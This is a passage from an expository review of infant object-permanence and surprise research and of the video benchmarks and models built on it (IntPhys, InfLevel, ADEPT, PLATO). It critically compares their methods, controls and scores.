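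In a 2006 study of 2-year-olds, Mash and colleagues removed this problem with a ramp that could tilt either way. A puppet opened one door, and on the critical trials there was no ball behind it. Children looked longer when the ball should have been behind that door than when it should have been behind another. Keen and Shutts infer from this that the children had predicted where the ball would stop. But once the door was open, the children could see the empty stretch of ramp beside the wall, and on ten other trials the puppet had found the ball beside the wall. They may therefore have recognised that something was missing without having predicted anything.

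Recognising a wrong outcome still takes more than a preference for novelty, because a child has to remember the ball and take the wall into account to notice that the ball could not have passed it. But if infants only judge outcomes afterwards, their surprise differs from a model's surprise score, which usually measures the error in a prediction made beforehand. Stahl and Kibbe cite a 2016 experiment by Téglás and Bonatti as evidence that infants do sometimes predict. The infants looked ahead to the most likely path of a hidden object, and looked longer when the object took a different one.

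Some researchers propose that the knowledge behind longer looking is confined to the visual system. Hood and colleagues find this implausible, because a visual system that worked out where objects were would be of little use if it could not guide the hand. Others doubt that it makes sense to ask what a child knows apart from a particular task. If they are right, the age at which infants begin to look longer and the age at which they begin to search are facts about behaviour on two different tasks, and neither is the age at which infants acquire object permanence.

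### Measuring surprise by pupil size

Researchers measuring pupil size can show infants the same final picture after different events, so the picture itself cannot explain a difference in pupil size. In their doorway experiment, Pätzold and Liszkowski found a difference in 19 infants aged 18 months but not in 28 infants aged 10 months. The direct comparison between the two ages was not significant (p = 0.070), so the experiment does not establish a developmental change. Even the older infants did not react when a toy appeared in a doorway that should have been empty.

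In 2012, Sirois and Jackson also found no sign of surprise in the pupils of 10-month-olds who watched a version of the rotating screen experiment. But in 2009 they had reported that the pupils of 8-month-olds widened when a train went into a tunnel and came out a different colour. Infants in Wilcox's looking-time experiments did not use colour to tell objects apart until 11.5 months, so pupil measurements do not always put an ability at a later age than looking times do.

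Michel, Langeloh and colleagues (2025), in *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, ran a broader test and preregistered their main analysis. Infants aged 9 to 10 months saw sequences of three still pictures, the last of which showed an expected or unexpected outcome for 5 seconds. The sequences concerned solidity, number, whether objects hold together, and people's actions. Pupil size did not differ between expected and unexpected outcomes, overall (p = 0.94) or in any of the four areas.

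The study could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers had planned to use data from 30 infants. They tested 65 but could use the data from only 21, mostly because the others did not complete enough usable trials. Many of the infants also wore a cap for recording brain activity, which may have made them fussier.

Michel and colleagues analysed the data in 3,058 ways to check whether their analysis choices had hidden an effect. Pupils were significantly wider for unexpected outcomes in 6.5% of these analyses and for expected outcomes in 0.2%. Together, these made 205 significant results, compared with an average of about 151 when the researchers shuffled the labels at random (p = 0.034), so there may be a very small effect.

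The same pictures had produced a difference in brain activity in an overlapping group of infants, so the infants probably did tell the outcomes apart. Looking times in the pupil study did not differ either, perhaps because 5 seconds was too short. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that pupil size reliably measures surprise at this age, but it is not strong evidence that infants lack the expectations.

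### Looking at a parent, and other measures

Infants often turn to a parent when something puzzles them. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, asked whether these turns could distinguish surprise from novelty. They habituated 20 six-month-olds to a hand placing a toy behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal the toy. For half the infants, the hand then brought a new toy, and the screen dropped to reveal it. For the others, the hand brought the familiar toy, but the screen revealed a different one.

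Infants in both groups looked at the stage longer than before, by similar amounts. Only those who saw the impossible switch turned to their parent more often, averaging 0.38 turns on the last habituation trial and 1.88 on the first test trial. The infants who were shown a new toy in the ordinary way averaged 1.1 turns.

Dunn and Bremner conclude that turning to a parent is a better measure of violated expectation than looking time. The idea is promising, but the evidence is limited, because the two groups differed only on the first test trial and each had only ten infants. The averages of 1.88 and 0.38 may also leave out some infants, since whole-number counts could produce them with eight infants but not with ten.

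Stahl and Kibbe cite this experiment in arguing that looking times do reflect expectations, because other measures lead to the same conclusion. In 2006 Berger and colleagues recorded infants' brain activity while showing them events like those with Wynn's dolls. The infants looked longer at the wrong number and showed activity over the frontal regions that researchers associate with detecting errors. In 2022 Perez and Feigenson showed infants a toy car that seemed to pass through a wall. Infants usually prefer to explore such a car, but they lost this preference after seeing that the wall had a hole in it. The change is hard to explain by novelty, since the hole accounts for the event without making it less new.

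Other measures only partly agree with looking time. Pupil measurements often show no effect, and infants start searching with their hands months after they start looking longer. Much of the evidence from exploration and brain activity comes from infants in the second half of their first year, when many are close to searching for hidden toys. For the expectations that researchers report at 2.5 to 4 months, looking time is still nearly the only evidence.

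## IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks made from infant trials

Psychologists were comparing computer models with infants well before the first video benchmarks of 2018. Munakata's network learned to predict the return of a hidden ball. Schlesinger and Casey, in *Visual Expectations in Infants*, instead used a simulated observer that could neither remember nor predict, so its behavior could not reflect an expectation about a hidden object.

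The model processed a simple animation of Baillargeon's hidden-car experiment. Its input was sharp in one small area and blurred elsewhere, and it learned by trial and error to keep the car in the sharp area. In the test events that followed, the car emerged as usual, which was possible when a box stood behind the track but impossible when the box stood on it. The model kept the sharp area mostly at the centre of the scene, less at the right and least at the left. In the impossible event, it kept the sharp area more at the centre and less at the left than in the possible event.

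Schlesinger and Casey then repeated the experiment with 20 six-month-olds. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, but the difference was reliable only among those who saw it first. The model correctly predicted how the centre, right and left would rank by looking time, but it predicted the difference between the two events less well. During the impossible event, infants who saw it first looked longer at the centre, as the model did, but they also looked longer at the right, where the car came out, and the model did not. They may have been surprised to see the car, or the box may have disrupted their tracking and left them searching where the car usually reappeared.

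The model explains only part of the infants' looking behavior, but it shows that a system with no memory can respond differently to the two events because the box stands in a different place. IntPhys was designed to remove visible differences of this kind.

### How IntPhys works

A benchmark is a fixed test that researchers use to compare models. For *IntPhys 2019*, Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) made a benchmark from short videos rendered with a game engine. A model has to give each video a plausibility score, which is the opposite of a surprise score, so more surprising videos score lower. Three blocks of videos test object permanence, shape constancy (objects keep their shape) and continuity.

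*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (Melnik, Schiewer and colleagues, 2023) reviews 16 benchmarks and describes only IntPhys's task as judging whether an event is physically feasible. In most of the others, a model answers questions, predicts an outcome or acts on a scene.

The videos come in matched sets of four. In the simplest set on object permanence, a scene begins with one object or two. A screen rises, hides everything behind it and drops again, and the scene ends with one object or two. Combining the two beginnings with the two endings gives four videos:

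| | Ends with one object | Ends with two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Begins with one object | Possible | Impossible |
| Begins with two objects | Impossible | Possible |

The possible pair and the impossible pair contain exactly the same frames, so a model cannot tell them apart by looking at frames one at a time. Suppose that a model gives the two beginnings the scores a₁ and a₂ and the two endings the scores b₁ and b₂, and adds the two parts to get a score for each video. The totals are:

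- possible videos: (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂)
- impossible videos: (a₁ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₁)

These totals are always equal, however much higher the model scores scenes with two objects. To do better than chance, it would have to score the same ending differently depending on how the video began.

Each block has 18 scenarios, which combine three features of the scene:

- The change happens in plain view or behind a screen.
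- The objects stay still, move and undergo one violation, or move and undergo two.
- There are one, two or three objects.

When there are two violations, the second reverses the first. For example, an object might vanish behind one screen and reappear after the next, so a model that compares only the start and end of the video will miss both violations. The test set has 200 videos per scenario, or 3,600 per block, with varied shapes, textures, paths and camera positions. Researchers can use a smaller development set of 360 videos per block to decide how to compute a plausibility score before they submit results.

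Riochet and colleagues also supply 15,000 training videos, 21 hours in all, with objects and screens like those in the test. These videos show only possible events, so a model has no examples of impossible ones to learn from. It has to learn what normally happens and give a low score to anything else. The training material includes outlines of the objects in each frame, but for the test videos nothing indicates which outlines in successive frames belong to the same object, and a model must work this out as part of the test.

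### Two ways to count errors

The relative error rate compares videos only within their matched set. It is the share of sets in which the possible videos' scores add up to less than the impossible videos' scores.

The absolute error rate compares videos across the whole test. It equals 1 − AUC, where AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random possible video scores higher than a random impossible one. The absolute error rate is therefore the share of all possible–impossible pairs that the model ranks wrongly, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives about 0.5 on both measures.

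Relative and absolute error can differ widely. For example, a model might score the possible videos in a set −1.0 and −1.2, and the impossible ones −1.5 and −0.9. The possible videos have the higher total, −2.2 against −2.4, so the relative error is 0. But the impossible video that scored −0.9 ranks above both possible ones, so the model is wrong on two of the four pairings of a possible video with an impossible one, and its absolute error is 0.5, no better than guessing.

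The absolute measure is harder because some scenes are more difficult to predict than others. A model may make larger errors on a possible video of three moving objects than on an impossible video of one stationary object. The relative measure is closer to an infant experiment, since an infant who looks for a long time at every event can still look longer at the impossible event than at the matching possible one.

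### The first models and the adults

Riochet and colleagues tested two kinds of neural network. Early attempts to predict the pixels of future frames failed to produce convincing motion, so the networks instead predicted a simplified map that marked each part of the picture as background, screen or object. They received two frames and predicted the map either 5 or 35 frames later (about a third of a second or 2.3 seconds). Each video's plausibility score was that of its least plausible frame.

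The researchers also recruited 540 adults online to rate 40 videos each, from 1 (most implausible) to 6 (most plausible). The adults knew that some videos showed impossible events, but not what kind. The table gives error rates for the adults and for a convolutional network (a standard design for images) that predicted 5 frames ahead.

| Block | Where the change happens | Network, relative error | Network, absolute error | Adults |
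|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | In view | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Object permanence | Behind a screen | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Shape constancy | In view | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Shape constancy | Behind a screen | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Continuity | In view | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Continuity | Behind a screen | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The network made no relative errors when an object appeared or vanished in plain view in a motionless scene, but it performed at chance when this happened behind a screen. Predicting five frames ahead is usually not enough to span an occlusion, which would explain the failure. Riochet and colleagues write that predicting 35 frames ahead helped with hidden changes, but their figures show no improvement, with relative errors between 0.48 and 0.52.

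These networks therefore showed no sign of object permanence, which a single average would have concealed. The network's mean relative error on the object permanence block, across visible and hidden changes, is 0.29. This looks respectable only because the network did well on changes that happened in full view.

Adults rated each video on its own, so it is fairer to compare them with the network's absolute error. On that measure, they did at least as well as the network in every row. But they made errors on 13% of the easiest videos, in which a single stationary object stayed in view. They earned a dollar for about seven minutes' work, and some were probably not watching closely, so their 30% error rate on hidden changes is a poor estimate of what an attentive adult can do.

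When moving objects broke continuity behind a screen, adults performed at about chance level (0.51 with one violation and 0.52 with two). Riochet and colleagues suggest that the adults had limited attention and took shortcuts, such as checking that the number of objects was the same at the start and end. Adults do believe that objects move along unbroken paths, so failure on these videos is weak evidence that a model or a person lacks this principle.

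The networks represent the state of the field in 2018 and 2019, and their scores are long out of date. In 2025, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA could pick out the impossible video in 98% of pairs from the development set. A successor to IntPhys with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras had also appeared by 2025.

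### What identical frames do not control for

Using the same frames in possible and impossible videos removes one important source of error, but it leaves at least three others.

The cancellation shown above works when researchers add or average a video's frame scores, but not when they take the lowest, as Riochet and colleagues did. Suppose that a model has no memory and gives two objects a lower plausibility score (−2) than one object (−1). If each video gets the lower score of its two halves, the possible videos get −1 and −2, while both impossible videos get −2, because each shows two objects at some point. The possible videos have the higher total, so the relative error is 0. The networks of 2018 evidently gained nothing from this, since they stayed at chance on hidden changes. If a model did better, researchers would need to check whether it relied on memory, for example by clearing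 its memory while the screen is up.

Another problem is that videos made of identical frames can still differ in the transitions between them. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, point out that violations such as an object jumping from place to place also depart from the low-level statistics of natural motion. A model with no notion of an object may therefore give them a low score because the picture changed abruptly. This applies most clearly to changes in plain view, where the networks did well. A screen that stays up long enough separates the two halves of the video, so there is no abrupt jump to detect.

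The remaining problem is that, in the simplest sets, a model could succeed on hidden changes by comparing the last scene with its memory of the first, without representing anything behind the screen in between. Only the possible videos in these sets end with the same number of objects as they began with. Meltzoff and Moore raised the same objection to the rotating screen experiment. Infant researchers can respond with a control in which the scene changes for an ordinary reason, such as a hand adding a doll. IntPhys has no such videos, so a high score on hidden changes would show that a model remembers objects, but not that it expects them to persist while they are out of sight.

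Riochet and colleagues acknowledge a different limit, that IntPhys measures what affects a model's predictions, not whether the model can use that information to answer a question or plan an action. The gap between looking and searching in infants suggests that this distinction matters.

### InfLevel

Baillargeon and other infancy researchers helped to design the next benchmark. Weihs, Yuile and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Progress to Infant-Level Physical Reasoning in AI*, introduced InfLevel, a collaboration between psychologists at the University of Illinois and the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a non-profit research institute. The team filmed some of the videos in an infant laboratory and generated others in a simulator. Most of the events involve covers and containers:

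- **Continuity:** an object appears or disappears under a cover.
- **Solidity:** an object seems to pass through a cover. For example, the cover slides away and the object stays behind, as though it had gone through the cover's back.
- **Gravity:** an object floats in the middle of a tube or falls through a closed container.

Weihs and Kembhavi, in *Is AI smarter than an infant?*, describe one of the gravity trials. A person holds a cup that has either a solid bottom or a hole and drops a pen into it, and the pen either stays in the cup or falls out. As in IntPhys, there are two possible and two impossible combinations:

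| | The pen stays in the cup | The pen falls out |
|---|---|---|
| Cup with a solid bottom | Possible | Impossible |
| Cup with a hole in the bottom | Impossible | Possible |

In the gravity trials, a model cannot succeed just by noticing that something has changed, because whether the pen should fall depends on the kind of cup. The model has to identify the kind of cup, remember it, and use it to predict what the pen will do. This makes the gravity trials a better test of physical expectations than the simplest sets in IntPhys, but it also gives a model more ways to fail. Garrido and colleagues note that the solidity and gravity trials depend on information from an earlier event. A model that processes only a few seconds of video at a time may have lost that information before the pen drops, and its failure would then not show whether it expects unsupported things to fall.

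Weihs and colleagues tested ten neural network architectures designed for understanding video. In 60 experiments with different training and scoring methods, the models performed at or near chance on continuity, solidity and gravity. Adults were almost always right in exploratory tests, according to AI2's guide to the benchmark, which has the same title as the paper. Their results set a much clearer standard than the adult ratings for IntPhys and make it unlikely that the videos themselves are confusing.

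Weihs and Kembhavi add that some models often rated the impossible event as less surprising than the possible one, for example rating a floating pen as less surprising than a falling one. A model that guesses will do this about half the time, so these ratings are evidence of a mistaken expectation only if they occur more often than chance would produce.

V-JEPA later reached 62% on the filmed videos, so InfLevel remained difficult for a model that had nearly solved the development set of IntPhys.

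### Why InfLevel forbids training

Machine learning researchers often test what a model has learned by showing it labelled examples and training a simple formula, usually a linear probe, to predict the labels from the numbers inside the model. The model itself stays unchanged. InfLevel allows no training on its videos, not even of a linear probe.

A readout trained on labelled videos might learn the physics itself. Suppose a model's internal numbers record what was under a cover at the start and end of a video, but the model doesn't use the first to predict the second. Training could teach the readout which combinations count as impossible. The score would then rise, even though the model had only supplied a good description of the pictures. AI2 distinguishes between what a model "can learn" and what it "currently understands", and InfLevel is meant to measure only the second.

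AI2 also defends the rule by arguing that infants are tested the same way. This is right about labels, since nobody tells an infant which events are impossible, but less accurate about experience. Most infants in these experiments first get used to the stage, whereas the models in InfLevel are shown an unfamiliar laboratory, a pair of hands and a row of coloured cups with no such preparation. Weihs and Kembhavi explain that the tests measured whether the videos were anomalies compared with those the models had seen before. If everything in a video is unusual for a model, the violation may make little difference to its score. IntPhys avoids this problem by providing training videos of possible events, but a model can then become specialised in one artificial world.

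Banning readouts can also lead to underestimating a model that, like Munakata's network, holds information its output does not use. A poor result on InfLevel shows only that the model and the scoring method together do not detect the violation. AI2 writes that a poor result suggests "a fundamental failure" of the model's internal representation, but that claim is too strong unless other scoring methods have also failed. Weihs and colleagues tried several, which strengthens their claim about the models of 2022.

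AI2 is more cautious about interpreting success. It warns that because the events are so tightly controlled, someone could design a shortcut that scores well, so a good result needs to be considered alongside how the model was built and trained.

### A dataset sorted by event category

Infants take an object's height into account months earlier when the object goes behind a screen than when it goes into a container. Neither IntPhys nor InfLevel varies height in this way, so neither can show whether a model follows a similar pattern.

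A third dataset could in principle. Dasgupta, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark for Modeling Violation-of-Expectation in Physical Reasoning Across Event Categories*, worked with Baillargeon and her former collaborator Su-hua Wang to create 25,000 animated trials, each with an expected and a surprising version. There are 5,000 trials in each of five categories:

- **Support:** an object lands near the edge of a surface and either stays or falls.
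- **Occlusion:** an object passes behind a screen whose middle section is lower than its sides, and should show above it only if tall enough.
- **Containment:** an object drops into a container, and should stick out only if it is taller than the container.
- **Collision:** two objects meet head-on, with equal or different sizes and speeds.
- **Barrier:** an object moves towards a soft barrier, a solid one or one with an opening, behind a screen.

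Each video has labels for the relevant facts, such as an object's height, and for the rules that connect those facts to the outcome. In a containment trial, one label records whether the object is taller than the container, and another records whether it sticks out. These labels correspond roughly to the variables in Baillargeon's account of infants' physical reasoning.

Dasgupta and colleagues built a model that uses the labels. A neural network estimates the features of a scene, and decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no rules, predict the outcome from those features. A video counts as surprising if the prediction differs from the actual outcome. The researchers also tested a version that predicted the outcome directly, without the trees, and a plain neural network that received no labels for features or rules. The models learned only from videos with expected outcomes.

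Fifty adults rated how surprising they found 500 of the videos, and each adult saw only one version of any trial. The hit rate is the share of trials in which the surprising version got the higher surprise score, with ties counted as half.

| Event category | Adults | Model with decision trees | Model without decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 68.6% | 67.6% | 62.9% |
| Occlusion | 84.4% | 90.7% | 81.8% |
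| Containment | 94.6% | 85.5% | 81.1% |
| Collision | 78.8% | 53.2% | 49.1% |
| Barrier | 88.3% | 76.8% | 74.5% |

Adults did worst on support because the camera angle made it hard to judge how far an object hung over the edge. The model did worst on collisions, where it estimated speeds poorly.

These scores are not comparable with those on IntPhys or InfLevel, because the researchers gave the model the true outcome of every video. The model still had to work out what should happen, but it did not have to recognise the outcome from the video, which can itself be difficult in a hidden-object task.

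The plain neural network scored exactly 50% in every category. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that a model trained from start to finish on video alone, without built-in help, will not work on such tasks. Their experiment cannot support this conclusion, because they trained the network to label videos as expected or surprising but showed it only expected ones. It learned to answer "expected" every time, as any network would, however much physics it could have learned. The networks in IntPhys also saw only possible events, but they could learn from them because their task was to predict what came next.

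The researchers also trained their main model only on the surprising videos, as if those showed how the world worked. It then did better than chance at treating the ordinary videos as violations, though it did worse than before in most categories. So the model's structure determines which facts it considers, but not what physics it expects. This reverses Baillargeon's account, in which infants start with the principles and learn which facts matter.

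Researchers could use the dataset to test whether a model, like infants, takes height into account in occlusion events before containment events, but they would have to train one model on all the categories and test it repeatedly as it learned. Dasgupta and colleagues trained a separate model on each category and reported its final score. The dataset also has no events with covers or tubes, for which infants' delays are longest.

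### What the benchmarks keep and drop

Like the infant experiments, the three tests compare a possible event with a matched impossible one. They differ in what a model sees beforehand and in how closely their events follow those in the experiments.

| | Infant experiments | IntPhys | InfLevel | Dasgupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Usually a few trials on the same stage | 21 hours of possible events | No training on the benchmark | Expected events, with labels for features and rules |
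| Matching | Two events, often with a separate control group | Four videos made from the same frames | Combinations of objects and outcomes, such as cups with and without a hole | Two versions of each trial |
| Closest infant events | – | A change in number or shape behind a screen | Covers and containers | Screens, containers and barriers |
| Response | Looking time | Plausibility score | Plausibility score | Surprise score |

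IntPhys matches the appearance of its possible and impossible videos most closely, but it is the least closely based on particular infant experiments. Its object permanence block resembles Wynn's doll experiment without the hand that adds or removes dolls. The nearest infant counterpart is the empty-hand control that Slater and colleagues ran. IntPhys doesn't test solidity, so it has no version of the experiments with the rotating screen, the hidden car or the ball that rolls through a wall.

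InfLevel follows the original infant experiments much more closely, but the ages given for its principles do not always apply to the events in its videos. For instance, AI2 says that infants respond to violations of gravity by 4.5 months, citing their surprise when an object floats unsupported. But to predict whether a pen will fall through a cup, as in the videos, an infant must also remember whether the cup had a hole. AI2's evidence for solidity includes the rotating screen experiment, whose interpretation psychologists still dispute. A model that fails these trials has failed something that adults find easy, but not necessarily something that every 4-month-old could do.

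The most important omission from the benchmarks is the control conditions, such as the hint trials that gave infants an explanation for the missing rabbit. InfLevel's gravity trials come closest, since showing a hole in the cup makes an otherwise impossible fall ordinary. IntPhys could include a similar hint by showing the model a second object waiting behind the screen before the number changes. This should lower the measured surprise at the change for a model that predicts objects will persist, but not for one that only compares the first scene with the last.

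## ADEPT and PLATO, models that are given objects

Many developmental psychologists think that infants understand physical events by picking out the separate objects in a scene, keeping track of each one and working out how they affect one another. ADEPT, from 2019, and PLATO, from 2022, are computer models built on this idea. They are object-centred models, which represent a scene as a list of separate objects. Newer video models perform better, but ADEPT and PLATO are still the clearest test of the psychologists' idea, because both were compared on the same videos with networks that had no list of objects.

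Both models also start with some of what infants would have to be born with or work out for themselves, including part of what object permanence requires. This limits what we can learn from the models about where infants' expectations come from.

### How ADEPT follows a hidden object

Smith, Mei and colleagues, including Spelke, introduced ADEPT (Approximate Derenderer, Extended Physics and Tracking) in the 2019 paper *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*.

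Derendering turns a picture into a description of the scene, the reverse of rendering. In ADEPT, one neural network outlines the objects in a frame, and another estimates each object's size, position, velocity and rotation. ADEPT describes every object as either a thin slab (usually a screen) or an ellipsoid (a stretched or flattened ball). It discards finer details so that it can handle objects it wasn't trained on. Smith and colleagues also argue that young infants pay little attention to shape when they track objects. This claim fits the experiments by Xu and Carey better than those by Wilcox, in which infants used shape to tell objects apart at 4.5 months.

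A physics engine, the kind of program that moves objects around in a video game, then calculates where everything should be a moment later. The engine keeps track of every object, even when something hides it. ADEPT therefore has object permanence built in rather than learning it, as Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*. ADEPT tests whether a system with this assumption can detect violations in raw video and respond to them as people do.

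ADEPT cannot know exactly where a hidden object is, so it keeps many guesses at once using a method called a particle filter. Each guess, or particle, is a full description of the scene, and its weight reflects how well it has predicted the video so far. Suppose that a cube slides behind a screen:

1. While the cube is in view, the guesses nearly agree and differ only slightly in the cube's speed and position.
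2. Once the screen hides the cube, the physics engine keeps moving it in every guess. The guesses drift apart, but they all predict the same view of the screen, so their weights hardly change.
3. If the cube does not come out on time, the guesses in which it should have done so lose weight. Guesses in which it slowed down or stopped gain weight.
4. When the screen drops, ADEPT compares each guess with what is there.

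An ordinary physics engine would never produce a guess in which the cube had vanished, so ADEPT would have no way to account for an empty stage. Smith and colleagues therefore extended the engine to redraw an object's existence or velocity at random, with a very low probability.

ADEPT's surprise at any moment is the negative logarithm of the probability that its guesses gave to the new view. To calculate that probability, it multiplies each guess's weight by the probability of the view under that guess and adds up the results. For example, suppose that guesses with a cube behind the screen have a total weight of 0.98 and guesses without one have 0.02. Suppose also that a guess gives a probability of 0.9 to a view that fits it and 0.001 to one that does not. When the screen drops, the surprise is:

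- cube present: −ln(0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.001) ≈ 0.13
- cube missing: −ln(0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.9) ≈ 4.0

After the empty stage appears, the guesses without a cube hold about 95% of the weight, so ADEPT in effect treats the cube as gone. A video's surprise score is the highest surprise at any moment in the video.

### ADEPT's eight scenarios

Smith and colleagues trained the perception networks on 1,000 videos of objects moving without collisions or violations. They then tested ADEPT on 1,512 videos showing objects absent from the training videos in eight scenarios, most of them taken from infant experiments. They also tested three networks without object representations. Two were of the kinds tested on IntPhys, and the third had a memory.

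The score is the percentage of cases in which a violation video got a higher surprise score than a control video from the same group, so chance is 50%. The last column gives the best of the three networks' scores in each scenario, which overstates their performance, since no single network did that well in every scenario.

| Scenario | Violation | ADEPT | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | An extra object appears behind a screen | 77% | 63% |
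| Vanish | An object disappears behind a screen | 83% | 52% |
| Overturn (long) | A screen rotates through an object, then rotates back and reveals it | 73% | 84% |
| Overturn (short) | The same, but the video ends after the first rotation | 79% | 81% |
| Discontinuous (invisible) | One object gets from one screen to another without crossing the gap | 79% | 77% |
| Discontinuous (visible) | One object crosses the gap in view, but the screens drop to reveal two | 80% | 82% |
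| Delay | An object passes behind a wide screen impossibly fast | 76% | 60% |
| Block | An object ends up on the far side of a wall | 68% | 52% |

ADEPT scored 79% overall, and the three networks scored 63%, 57% and 47%. ADEPT was the only model above chance in every scenario. Its advantage was largest when an object vanished behind a screen, a case in which all three networks were at chance.

The results for the rotating screen give less support to the idea that a model needs objects. The best network did at least as well as ADEPT, although it had no representation of a box for the screen to hit. The possible and impossible videos in this set do not contain the same frames, so a network could give the full rotation a higher score only because that movement was harder to predict. Psychologists raised a similar objection to the original experiment. High scores on these two scenarios are therefore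 weak evidence of object permanence in any model.

ADEPT's mistakes usually came from its approximations. In one case, it estimated the screen's rotation incorrectly and kept a hypothesis in which the object was still underneath. In another, an object appeared just beyond a wall that should have stopped it. ADEPT measured only the distance between the object's expected and actual positions, did not account for the wall between them, and treated the small difference as a perceptual error.

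ADEPT scored 73% on the object permanence block of IntPhys after Smith and colleagues retrained its perception on that benchmark's videos. The other networks scored between 53% and 65%. Smith and colleagues do not separate changes in plain view from changes behind a screen, so the 73% does not show how well ADEPT handled the hidden changes. ADEPT's score is also well below V-JEPA's later score on the IntPhys development set, though the two models were tested on different sets of videos.

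### Comparing ADEPT with adults

Sixty adults rated how surprising they found the events in some of these videos, from 0 to 100. ADEPT's scores were close to the adults' ratings in six of the eight scenarios but clearly different in the other two, Block and Create. Its pattern of scores across the scenarios was more than twice as close to the adults' pattern as any other model's was.

However, ADEPT did not fully agree with the adults. *The fine structure of surprise in intuitive physics* (Smith, Mei and colleagues, 2020) reports that the adults rated the violation as more surprising than the controls in all 64 scenes. Across the full set of videos, ADEPT got 17% to 32% of comparisons wrong, depending on the scenario. Its near-human results come from the smaller set that the adults saw.

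The 2020 study also asked 60 new adults to press a key whenever something surprised them, and another 95 to choose an explanation afterwards. The two groups' answers sometimes conflicted. When an object got from one screen to another without crossing the gap, 69% of key presses came only at the end, when the screens dropped and one object was missing. These adults had apparently assumed that there were two objects, as Aguiar and Baillargeon proposed for infants watching a toy mouse. Yet the adults who chose explanations said that the object had teleported in 71% of these events, which would have happened before the screens dropped. In the long version of the rotating screen, 56% of the adults pressing a key noted more than one surprise, but only 23% of those choosing explanations gave more than one.

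This matters for infant research because a single looking time cannot show whether an infant noticed a violation as it happened or only when the outcome made no sense. ADEPT calculates its surprise moment by moment, so Smith and colleagues could compare its timing with the adults' timing. They assumed that a person would press the key whenever ADEPT's surprise passed a threshold, and chose the threshold and a delay of about one second to fit the adults' responses. The timing then matched fairly well in many scenarios. However, ADEPT did not reproduce the adults' reaction when an object first failed to come out from behind the screen, and its surprise at the long rotation came too early. The networks without objects gave no usable predictions of timing. The adults knew that odd things might happen in the videos, so even a good match with their responses would not show that infants react at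 the same moments.

### The Physical Concepts dataset

PLATO's makers wanted a model that learned its physics, and a test with stricter controls. Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2022), in *Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology*, created both. Their Physical Concepts dataset has 300,000 training videos, each lasting 2 seconds, in which simple blocks and balls roll, fall, collide, and go behind or into other things. The test has 5,000 matched sets of four videos for each of five concepts. One impossible event from each is:

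- **Continuity:** a ball rolls behind two pillars without appearing in the gap between them.
- **Object persistence:** a plank falls on an object and ends up flat on the floor, as if the object had vanished.
- **Solidity:** a block drops into a container and disappears, although it is too tall to fit.
- **Unchangeableness:** objects swap places behind a curtain.
- **Directional inertia:** a ball hits a heavy block at an angle and rolls straight back the way it came.

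The last of these does not test object permanence, because nothing hides the ball. Piloto and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation for the swapped objects, which is that they might have traded places if they could move by themselves.

In IntPhys, possible and impossible videos can still differ in the transitions between frames. Piloto and colleagues removed this difference by splicing videos together at a frame they shared. In the object persistence videos, one scene starts with an object on the floor and another with an empty floor. A plank then falls and briefly hides the spot where the object is or would be, so the two scenes look identical. After this shared frame, the plank either stays propped up or lies flat. Swapping the endings produces the two impossible videos.

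Suppose that a model predicts each frame only from the one before it. Let A and B be the last frames of the two beginnings, M the shared frame, and A′ and B′ the first frames of the matching endings. Writing e(A→M) for the error in predicting M from A, the total errors around the splice are:

- possible videos: e(A→M) + e(M→A′) + e(B→M) + e(M→B′)
- impossible videos: e(A→M) + e(M→B′) + e(B→M) + e(M→A′)

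The totals contain the same four terms, and the rest of the frames match too, so such a model cannot beat chance. To do so, a model must remember something from before the shared frame. It also cannot find the answer from an abrupt jump between two frames. Because Piloto and colleagues add up the errors over the whole video, they also avoid the problem that arises in IntPhys when researchers score a video by its least plausible frame.

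Even with splicing, a model could succeed just by comparing the scene after the curtain rises with its memory of the scene before. IntPhys has the same weakness.

### How PLATO works

PLATO stands for Physics Learning through Auto-encoding and Tracking Objects. It predicts each video one frame at a time:

1. The dataset supplies a correct outline of every visible object in the frame, and PLATO uses these outlines to separate the objects.
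2. A neural network compresses each object into an object code of 16 numbers, from which a second network can redraw it. Piloto and colleagues trained these networks only to redraw objects accurately, but some of the numbers came to represent properties such as position, height and shape.
3. PLATO keeps a separate memory for each object, along with a record of all that object's earlier codes.
4. It calculates how each object might affect every other one, for example when a ball is about to hit a block.
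5. It predicts every object's next code and turns the codes into a picture. The surprise score is the squared error between the predicted and actual pixels, added up over all frames.

Unlike ADEPT, PLATO has no physics engine. It learns how objects move by predicting the next object codes in the training videos, which show no impossible events.

Piloto and colleagues compared PLATO with two "flat" networks that represented the whole scene with a single code. One network's code had 16 numbers, the same as one PLATO object code. The other's had 128, as many as PLATO's eight object codes combined, and its predictor had about four million more adjustable parameters than PLATO's. The larger network did better, so the table uses its results. Each figure is the percentage of matched sets in which the impossible videos had the higher total surprise, averaged over five training runs.

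| Concept | PLATO | Larger flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89% | 71% |
| Directional inertia | 73% | 69% |
| Solidity | 72% | 50% |
| Object persistence | 68% | 51% |
| Unchangeableness | 66% | 49% |

PLATO was reliably above chance on all five concepts. The flat network was reliably above chance only on continuity, because its scores for directional inertia varied so much between training runs that the average could be due to luck (p = 0.065). But PLATO still got nearly a third of the sets wrong on object persistence, the concept closest to object permanence. Its differences in surprise were also small, with impossible videos producing roughly 9% more error than possible ones for continuity and about 1.4% more for unchangeableness.

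### Learning from 28 hours of video

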